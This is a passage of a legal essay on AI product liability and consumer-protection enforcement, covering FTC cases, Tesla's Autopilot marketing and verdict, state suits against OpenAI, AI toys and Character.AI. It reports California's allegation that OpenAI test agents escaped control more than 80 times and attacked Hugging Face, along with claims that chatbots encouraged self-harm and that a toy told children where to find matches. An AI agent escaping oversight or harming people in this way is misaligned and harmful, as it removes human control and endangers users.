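The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, searched them, accused them in public or called the police, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. According to the FTC, Rite Aid loaded the system with poor-quality images, did not test its accuracy before using it, and did not track how often it was wrong.

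The FTC called this unfair because customers suffered real harm and could hardly avoid a system that Rite Aid had not told them about. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement that banned it for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them. The case comes closer to product safety law than most of the FTC's AI cases because it dealt with testing, data quality and monitoring. But Rite Aid had stopped using the system more than three years before the FTC acted.

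Evolv, which sells scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals, advertised that its AI would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that these claims were deceptive. One school's scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. The settlement required Evolv to stop making unsupported claims and to let certain schools cancel their contracts. Schools that kept their scanners knew more about the risk, but they were no safer because the order set no minimum detection rate.

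DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, tell past subscribers about the service's limits, and stop claiming without evidence that it could replace a professional. The case was one of five that the FTC announced in September 2024 as "Operation AI Comply". According to the law firm Reed Smith, FTC staff described three of the five as familiar kinds of deceptive business-opportunity schemes.

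### The order the FTC took back

Another of the five companies, Rytr, sold a writing tool that could draft customer reviews. The FTC alleged that Rytr gave its users the means to deceive consumers, and that it was unfair to offer a tool that could produce many reviews without regard for accuracy. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled in 2024 and accepted a ban on selling any service for writing reviews. Two commissioners dissented, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, later became the FTC's chairman.

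On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside with Rytr's consent. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation. The FTC recognises at least three situations in which a supplier is responsible for deception by its customers: it gives them deceptive marketing material, it sells something inherently deceptive, or it knows or should know that the customer will use the product to break the law. The complaint established none of these, and it did not allege that anyone had published a false review. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the FTC's theory would equally condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters.

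The lack of any published false review is a serious gap in the original case against Rytr. Ferguson's comparison of the tool to a pencil is weaker, because a pencil doesn't compose a thousand detailed reviews. Still, a shop owner could use Rytr to draft a review of a supplier and correct it before posting, so a total ban also blocked honest uses.

Existing law is hard to rely on here because the FTC reached opposite conclusions about the same complaint, under the same statute, in about a year, and no judge ruled on either. The new majority also had a policy reason for its conclusion, since the White House had told the FTC in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to review past orders and undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The law firm blog Inside Privacy identifies the Rytr decision as the first result.

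An AI statute would not remove this problem, since an agency can neglect a new law as easily as an old one. Agencies should also be able to correct their mistakes. But a specific duty, such as testing a system before sale, leaves less to an official's judgment than a ban on "unfair" practices does. Discretion matters most in unfairness cases. The FTC still cites the DoNotPay case as an example of how it will hold companies accountable for deceiving consumers about their AI. But the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, expects the agency to require evidence of consumer harm before it uses its unfairness power.

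The FTC's reasoning also protects sellers of general-purpose tools more than product safety law would. A saw maker has to plan for foreseeable misuse by buyers in general, but by the FTC's account, the seller of a tool with honest uses is responsible for a customer's deception only if it has reason to know what that customer will do.

### California and the name "Autopilot"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and dealers, so it can threaten a company's sales over misleading advertising. From May 2021, Tesla marketed its driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Its website described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves, and the DMV filed accusations against Tesla's licences in November 2023.

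After hearing the case in July 2025, an administrative law judge found Tesla's marketing misleading and proposed suspending its manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings that December but softened the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla could either drop the name or confirm that its cars could operate without a person actively monitoring them, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025).

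Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot" from its California marketing, having already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla would keep its licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*).

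The threat to sales led Tesla to change its wording nearly five years after the advertising began, but the DMV did not require any change to the cars. The new wording can still improve safety if the old name led drivers to trust the car too much. It does not address drivers who understand the system and get bored, which is the problem the Autopilot recall tried to fix.

Tesla objected that no customer had complained. That is a poor defence to a charge of misleading advertising, since people who have been misled may not know it. The DMV did not have to show which customers had read Tesla's claims, but this does matter in private suits. In October 2026 a federal appeals court decertified a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims because there was no proof that every class member had seen the same statement on its website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving'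 False Ad Classes*.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT. It also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) combine consumer protection, product liability and older common-law claims. OpenAI has several obvious ways to contest them.

| Claim | What Florida alleges | A likely dispute |
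|---|---|---|
| Unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices (four counts) | OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable despite knowing it often gave false or dangerous information; it collected data from children under 13 without parental consent | Whether "safe" is specific enough to be false |
| Negligence and gross negligence | OpenAI tested too little, and Altman pushed out the GPT-4o model without sufficient safety review | Whether the state can claim damages for injuries to its residents |
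| Strict liability for design defect and failure to warn | ChatGPT offers suggestions about self-harm or violence without being asked, and causes addiction and cognitive decline in teenagers | Whether ChatGPT is a product, and whether it caused the harm |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | Whether families relied on the statement |
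| Public nuisance | ChatGPT endangers public health | Whether nuisance law covers the sale of a product |

Florida asks for damages, including punitive damages, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. It also asks for court orders to stop the alleged practices and restrict the collection of young children's data. The penalties could be very large if a court counted each conversation or user as a separate violation, but it might count far fewer violations.

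The design-defect count shows how hard it is to apply product liability to a chatbot. Florida argues that ChatGPT fails both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-utility test. Its proposed reasonable alternative design is a chatbot without the "harm-causing features" and a company that had listened to its safety researchers. Osorio could point to SawStop, a working mechanism with a price. Florida will probably need something equally concrete, such as an earlier model that ended dangerous conversations more reliably while remaining useful.

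The privacy group EPIC sees the suit as support for its view that "No law has an AI exemption", which is similar to what four federal agencies argued in 2023. A complaint is weak support because it contains only one side's allegations, and the court may reject the state's legal theory.

### Eight more states, then California

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. The states say the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to simulate compassion, which won users' trust and kept them talking. They allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. They mainly claim that OpenAI broke state consumer protection laws by misleading people about these risks.

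The states want civil penalties, damages and orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. Some also ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order would be highly unusual under a law written for misleading sales practices. A judge would have to define alignment, choose a test for it and supervise the result, which legislatures and specialist agencies normally do.

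OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It added that no system can be perfect and that it wants industry-wide policies, as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the incidents in the suits may predate that version. The states doubt that the current product is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

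If the protections work, they weaken the case for an order to change ChatGPT, but penalties for earlier conduct would remain possible. Pressure from several states can also produce safety measures without a ruling. Fortune reports that Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, in a deal that ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state. Those measures bind only Meta, though it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

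California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the escape of its agents during testing and their attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment, and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

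Nuisance law is useful here because it doesn't depend on a sale. The experimental models were not for sale to Hugging Face or anyone else, so a seller's ordinary duties to a buyer don't fit the incident well. But nuisance law has no prescribed test for whether an AI laboratory is secure. California also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages. In June OpenAI had said it was cooperating with a separate investigation by several states, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). A state can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, but that is slower than a standing duty to report, such as the one in NHTSA's order on crashes.

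All ten state suits are still at an early stage, and no court has decided whether OpenAI is liable.

### A teddy bear that explains matches

AI toys are the chatbots closest to an ordinary consumer product. A toy is plainly a product, it is made for children, and safety regulators already know what its maker is obliged to do. It is still unclear whether those obligations cover what the toy says.

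In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG published tests of several toys with built-in chatbots. The worst results came from Kumma, a teddy bear sold by the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. It told testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and explained how to light a match. In longer conversations it also discussed sexual practices in detail. The Miko 3 robot told a tester using a profile for a five-year-old where to find matches and plastic bags.

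The testers were adults who deliberately pressed the toys on difficult subjects, so the results don't show how often a child would hear such responses. A five-year-old would be less likely to start the sexual conversations but could easily ask where the matches are. PIRG also found that safeguards weakened as conversations went on, so a short test before sale could miss failures that appear later.

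FoloToy suspended sales and began a safety review. OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models for policy violations. Before the end of the month, FoloToy was selling the bear again and said it had strengthened the safeguards. The toy's withdrawal and return involved a consumer group, the seller and a supplier, but no public order from a safety regulator. By the end of 2025, no recall by the CPSC or a European authority over an AI toy's conversation had become public.

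American toys must meet a mandatory safety standard, and an outside laboratory must test those made for children aged 12 or under. The standard covers hazards such as small parts, magnets, batteries, flammable materials and toxic metals. It also limits how loud a toy may be, but it has no test for what a toy says, so Kumma could in principle pass every test and still explain how to light a match.

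The CPSC's recall power is broader than the standard. The agency can act on a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury, which its statute defines as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. The toy's directions to the matches could fit this definition, since a child might follow them and be burned. The sexual conversations fit much less well unless the agency could link them to illness. The FTC might treat the conversations as an unfair practice or, if the seller had advertised the toy as suitable for children, as deception. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the FTC opened an inquiry in September 2025 into the effects of chatbots on children.

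European toy law has a similar gap between its general duty and its specific requirements. The 2009 toy directive forbids toys that endanger children's safety or health in foreseeable use, which could cover dangerous advice, but its specific requirements concern physical, chemical, electrical and similar hazards. When Germany's network regulator acted against the talking doll My Friend Cayla in 2017, it objected to the doll's microphone, not to what the doll might say, and used a telecommunications law against hidden listening devices.

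European legislators have since filled part of the gap. A new toy regulation, which applies from August 2030, expressly includes children's mental health in the safety assessment. Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned AI that exploits a child's vulnerability to distort behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban might apply to a toy that kept urging a child to play with fire, but it would be much harder to apply to a single wrong answer.

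### Using consumer law against state AI laws

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which existing consumer law could displace some AI-specific laws. A December 2025 presidential order had required the agency to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". Both sitting commissioners voted to publish the proposal (FTC, 2026).

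The FTC reasons that AI companies lead users to expect a system designed to give them accurate answers and do what they ask. A company that secretly trains its model towards another goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving them. Errors caused by the technology's limits don't count as deception, but lying about how often they happen could. A company can protect itself by disclosing the other goal, though a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. The law firm Steptoe says this extends deception law from claims about AI products to the design of the models.

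Colorado's AI law is the FTC's main example. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants. The developer fears liability under state law if the rankings disadvantage one group, so it adjusts them without telling the employer. The FTC would treat the hidden adjustment as deceptive and not accept compliance with Colorado law as an excuse. It argues that federal law pre-empts state law where the two conflict.

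The employer has a reasonable interest in knowing about the adjustment. But if disclosing it is enough to avoid deception, the developer can adjust the rankings, tell the employer, and obey both laws. That makes the pre-emption argument much weaker, unless the state forbids disclosure or a court accepts that the state law obstructs the federal one in some other way. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) says the FTC might argue the latter, on the ground that such adjustments are difficult to disclose fully.

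The law firm also expects companies to object that "accuracy", "objectivity" and "ideological objectives" are not clearly defined. These terms are especially hard to apply to general-purpose models, which have to balance accuracy against safety and the user's circumstances. For example, a chatbot that refuses to tell a suicidal user the lethal dose of a drug is not doing what the user asked. The refusal probably isn't deceptive, because most people would expect it, but a developer facing an unfriendly agency might want firmer assurance of that.

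In a joint comment, the digital rights group EFF (2026) and its co-signatories asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that the proposal violates the First Amendment by letting the agency judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that Section 5 gives the FTC no power to pre-empt state AI laws that Congress has left in place. They also warn that the proposal's vague terms would let officials put informal pressure on developers. The FTC would probably reply that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply is stronger when a company has specifically promised neutrality than when the FTC infers the promise from what users generally expect.

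Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and the FTC has not announced a final version. A final statement would only be guidance, so a court would still have to decide whether Section 5 overrides Colorado's law.

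## A jury trial: Benavides v. Tesla

The state suits against OpenAI may take years to reach a jury, but *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash in Florida, went before a jury in 2025. The jurors had to decide whether an automated system was defectively designed, and they held Tesla liable for $243 million. Tesla has appealed.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo. Autopilot was steering. It limited the car to 45 mph on roads of this kind, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked SUV, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

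The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). It did not brake or warn McGee about any of them. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert.

### What the plaintiffs said was wrong with the car

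Benavides's family and Angulo had already settled with McGee, so Tesla was the only defendant. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of their four claims. According to the law firm WSHB, she dismissed the manufacturing defect claim for lack of evidence, because the car matched Tesla's design, and the negligent misrepresentation claim because she found that Tesla owed them no duty that could support it. The claims for design defect and failure to warn went to trial.

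Part of the design claim was about where Autopilot would work. Tesla's manual said its steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on roads like this one. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla did not respond. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only one, the Cadillac CT6, restricted it by location. The Cadillac also let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so Tesla considered it a different kind of system.

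The plaintiffs also attacked how Autopilot monitored drivers' attention. It sensed whether their hands were on the wheel, and a driver who ignored its warnings got a "strikeout" and lost the use of Autopilot. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over, shifting into Park and then back into Drive. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla had this history in its records but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

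Tesla argued that McGee was in control because the car had detected his hands on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. But this evidence also illustrates the plaintiffs' complaint, since a driver can hold the wheel while looking at the floor. A camera facing him might have detected that he was looking away, and four car models had one in 2019. It is less certain that a camera would have prevented the crash. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought the update in Tesla's 2023 recall would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot that day, but she conceded that he might have been distracted in a car without Autopilot.

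The claim that the car should have braked for the SUV was weaker. Tesla said that in 2019 emergency braking in any make of car responded only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. It also warned of false alarms, as the Chamber later did. Its car had recognised the SUV, but the software that did so collected data for future features and could not operate the brakes. The plaintiffs' other main expert, Alan Moore, never firmly concluded that the automatic braking should have worked.

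Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, reported that the warning claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. Tesla answered that McGee never read the manual, so better wording would have made no difference, and that nobody needs a warning against speeding while looking for a phone. That danger is obvious, but it is less obvious how much Autopilot will still do once the driver presses the accelerator. The car did, however, display a message that its cruise control would not brake.

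### How Tesla's marketing reached the jury

With the misrepresentation claim gone, the jury did not have to decide whether Tesla had misled McGee. There was no evidence that he had heard any of Elon Musk's claims about the car or seen the company's commercial, which said the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". McGee knew he had to stop at signs himself, but he testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

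The marketing still mattered because the consumer-expectations test depends on what an ordinary consumer would expect. Judge Bloom admitted Musk's general statements about Autopilot as evidence of those expectations but excluded his predictions about fully self-driving cars, a limit that Tesla says the plaintiffs' lawyers ignored. The plaintiffs therefore did not have to prove who had seen which statement, the problem that broke up the class action over Tesla's self-driving claims.

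Their evidence of widespread confusion was fairly weak. Cummings had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers, or about 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. That is a small share, but it would be a large number of drivers across Tesla's whole fleet.

### How the plaintiffs got the crash data

Tesla told the plaintiffs that some of the crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla North's *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict* (2025) reports that the data showed Autopilot had plotted a path straight through the couple.

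At trial the plaintiffs called three witnesses solely about Tesla's handling of the data, and argued that the company had hidden it because it knew it was at fault. Tesla calls allowing this the most damaging error of the trial. It says Judge Bloom had already rejected the accusation of bad faith, and that the plaintiffs' own experts confirmed that none of the relevant data had been deleted or corrupted. Bloom later ruled that the issue was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs' lawyers use it in their closing argument on liability.

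In October 2025, after the verdict, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, Electrek reports. The sanction makes it harder for Tesla to call the accusation baseless. But Tesla reasonably argues that its conduct after a crash is weak evidence of whether the car's design was defective.

The dispute also shows how much such cases depend on records that the defendant controls. Under the revised European directive, a product is presumed defective if the company disobeys an order to disclose evidence, but the plaintiffs in Florida had to rely on someone who could extract the data.

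### Dividing the fault and the money

Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding, with his foot on the accelerator, and was not looking at the road. He knew the junction well and admitted he could have stopped if he had been watching. But a crash can have more than one legal cause, and Judge Bloom held before trial that McGee's conduct did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he said he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

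In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It put the losses at $59 million for Benavides's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and $70 million for Angulo, or $129 million in total. Insurance Journal gives Tesla's share as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which together make up about 33 percent of that total.

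| | Total loss | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.47 million | $39.53 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million | $46.90 million |
| Both | $129 million | $42.57 million | $86.43 million |

Tesla does not have to cover McGee's share, so the plaintiffs can recover only the part of it that he paid in his settlement. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the company's total to $242.57 million.

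If McGee, the driver, had been injured himself, the same percentages could have left him with nothing, even if the jury had found the same defect. In most states, a claimant who bears most of the fault can't recover anything, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. A few states would let him collect Tesla's 33 percent, or $3.3 million for a $10 million injury.

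Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, so this rule weakens Tesla's incentive to protect inattentive drivers. In the economic model of liability, the rule lowers *q*, the chance that a victim sues and wins. Courts in those states could find the design defective and still make Tesla pay in only a minority of the crashes the design helps to cause.

In February 2026 Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. The case is good evidence that existing product liability law can cover an automated driving system without an AI statute. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the conditions were favourable. The injuries were physical, everyone knew which company had made the system, and the car had recorded what happened. The judgment does not require Tesla to change any cars. NHTSA had obtained a recall of Autopilot in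 December 2023, well before the trial.

### The appeal

Tesla's appeal is before the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case-tracking page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling has been reported since.

Tesla's supporters, including the Chamber, say Florida law does not require a carmaker to adopt features that go beyond the industry norm. Their argument is stronger for automatic braking, because the plaintiffs named no car that would have braked for the SUV. It is weaker for location limits on driver assistance and for driver-facing cameras. The Florida statute refers to the technical knowledge of the time, and both features were technically possible in 2019, when at least one car had the limits and four had the cameras.

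A weakness in the braking theory could overturn the whole verdict. Tesla argued to Judge Bloom that nobody can tell which theory the jury accepted, and that she therefore had to order a new trial if the evidence was insufficient for even one of them. If the appeals court agrees, the plaintiffs may have to retry the case even if their argument about driver monitoring was sound.

The other main issue is punitive damages. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which its courts compare to manslaughter. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, argues that a company following industry standards can't meet that description. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 Florida appeals court decision that rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case. Judge Bloom considered *Banner* different because it arose at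 the pleading stage. The foundation replies that the plaintiff there asked for punitive damages only after both sides had exchanged evidence. *Banner* may be Tesla's best argument, because federal courts applying Florida law normally follow the state's appellate decisions.

Even if punitive damages are available, the amount may fall. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant". Judge Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters would apply it only to Tesla's $42.57 million share. They also argue that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than the compensatory damages here.

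| Outcome on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Award stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| None | $0 | $42.57 million |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gives an example in favour of using Tesla's share. A company that was 1 percent responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation, but under Judge Bloom's method it could owe $3 million in punitive damages, which would be hard to defend. However, punitive damages are meant to punish conduct, and a company's design may be just as reckless when a careless driver shares the blame.

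Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award. They argued that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation. But Florida is seeking punitive damages in its own case against OpenAI. The two positions can be consistent, but Florida will have to explain why OpenAI's conduct was worse.

A bill in the Florida Senate would have limited the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems. It died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor could introduce it again. Legislatures can narrow existing law, so even a final victory for the plaintiffs might not protect people injured later.

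### Trials Tesla won, and cases it settled

Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023. In April a Los Angeles jury found against a driver who said Autopilot had swerved her car into a kerb. In October another jury cleared the company over a crash that killed a driver who had been drinking, as Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts. The plaintiffs in both cases said Autopilot had steered the car off course, so they had to prove a malfunction. In *Benavides*, as in Osorio's table saw case, the plaintiffs could argue that the product was defective even if it had worked as designed.

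Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the *Benavides* verdict, according to a Reuters headline listed in Horvitz & Levy's *Tesla Ordered to Pay $243 Million in Fatal Autopilot Lawsuit*. It has since settled other cases. In June 2026, it settled one over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report.

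Another settlement, in September, ended a suit over the death of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire truck on a California motorway in 2023. His family said Tesla's advertising had led him to believe the car would drive itself. Tesla blamed him for ignoring its warnings. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and allowed the case to go to trial, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). A trial jury could have decided whether Tesla's marketing had misled a driver, a question the *Benavides* jury did not have to answer. The terms are confidential.

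### The Uber test crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but had been looking at her phone. The car's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving.

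The National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its safety drivers too little, and failing to guard against the complacency that automation encourages. These criticisms are similar to the complaints about Autopilot. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime.

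Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of probation. A criminal court can judge only those whom prosecutors charge, but a civil jury could have split the fault between her and Uber. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, and no jury ever divided the fault.

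## Chatbot injury suits

Families and former users have sued over suicides, delusions and killings that they say chatbots encouraged. Chatbot makers dispute that their software is a product, whereas nobody disputed that the car in *Benavides* was one. They also point out that a chatbot's output is words, and American law protects speech more strongly than machinery. Most rulings so far decide only which claims may go ahead, so most of the alleged facts are still unproven.

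### The app and the ideas in it

Character.AI is an app in which people talk to AI characters, many of them made by other users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies, in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he became addicted to the app and that this led to his death. Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the chatbot was a service and not a product.

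On 21 May 2025 Judge Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app", as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025), Garcia alleged four design defects: the characters had human mannerisms, and the app did not confirm users' ages, let them exclude indecent content, or give them a way to report problems. The judge reasoned that the conversations may have caused the harm, but were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

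By that reasoning, a claimant could redescribe most complaints about words as complaints about design, since every conversation in an app depends on the app's design. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction illusory because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. Goldman, a law professor and critic of such suits, would hold that intangible things are never products.

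I think the distinction holds up for some features and not for others.

An age check works the same way whatever the characters say, so a jury could assess it without reading any conversations. A jury could hardly judge human mannerisms separately from the conversations, because they consist largely of words. Goldman argued that an app can't be defective even for lacking an age check, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online. A month after he wrote, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites. That ruling doesn't extend to chatbots in general, but it means the First Amendment doesn't bar every online age-check requirement.

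### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

Character Technologies also argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech.

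This left the question open, and she could have answered it differently after hearing more. Goldman thinks that the output is obviously speech, because speech means stringing words together, and that the real question is who is speaking. He is probably right that it is speech in the ordinary sense, but that would not have ended the case, because fraud and defamation also consist of words and the law still punishes them.

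The company's argument from precedent was stronger. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company told the court that judges had consistently dismissed suits blaming media and technology companies for harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), for example, a California appeals court rejected a claim by the parents of a young man who died after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. Goldman also cites a recent Illinois ruling that rejected claims over the allegedly addictive design of the game Roblox.

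Records are an imperfect comparison because Osbourne sang the same words to everyone and could not know who was listening, while a chatbot writes its reply for one person, who may have just typed that he is in danger. That makes the harm easier to foresee, but it doesn't settle how much protection the reply deserves.

### Google as a supplier

Garcia sued Google as the maker of a component. A company that supplies a part can be liable for the finished product if it played a substantial role in integrating the part into that product. She alleged that engineers had first built the underlying model at Google, that Google had contributed technology to the app, and that it had given Character Technologies access to its cloud infrastructure. Judge Conway found these allegations sufficient for the claim to proceed. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025) reports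 that Google denied having created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

The judge also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly helped to distribute a defective product. Garcia relied partly on warnings from Google employees in 2021 that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Goldman points out that the judge could not consider what either company had done about the problem since then. When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. Her ruling can show that a legal theory is plausible, but not that the app was defective or caused the death.

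Goldman fears that any developer supplying a model for other companies' apps could now be strictly liable for what those apps do. The ruling seems narrower, because it relied on Google's alleged role in integrating the model. A developer that sells standard access to its model without working on the customer's product would have a better defence. OpenAI's exposure over the Kumma teddy bear, for instance, might depend on how much it helped FoloToy build the toy.

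### Why no appeals court reviewed the ruling

A defendant in federal court can't automatically appeal a refusal to dismiss, as the free-speech group FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The defendants in that case asked Judge Conway for permission to appeal early. FIRE supported them in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which describes AI as an integral tool for communicating and finding information. Conway refused permission in July 2025.

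The parties then settled, and the judge dismissed the case in January 2026, according to Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026). There was no final judgment to appeal, so her views on products, speech and component makers remain those of one trial judge, and other courts are free to disagree.

### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

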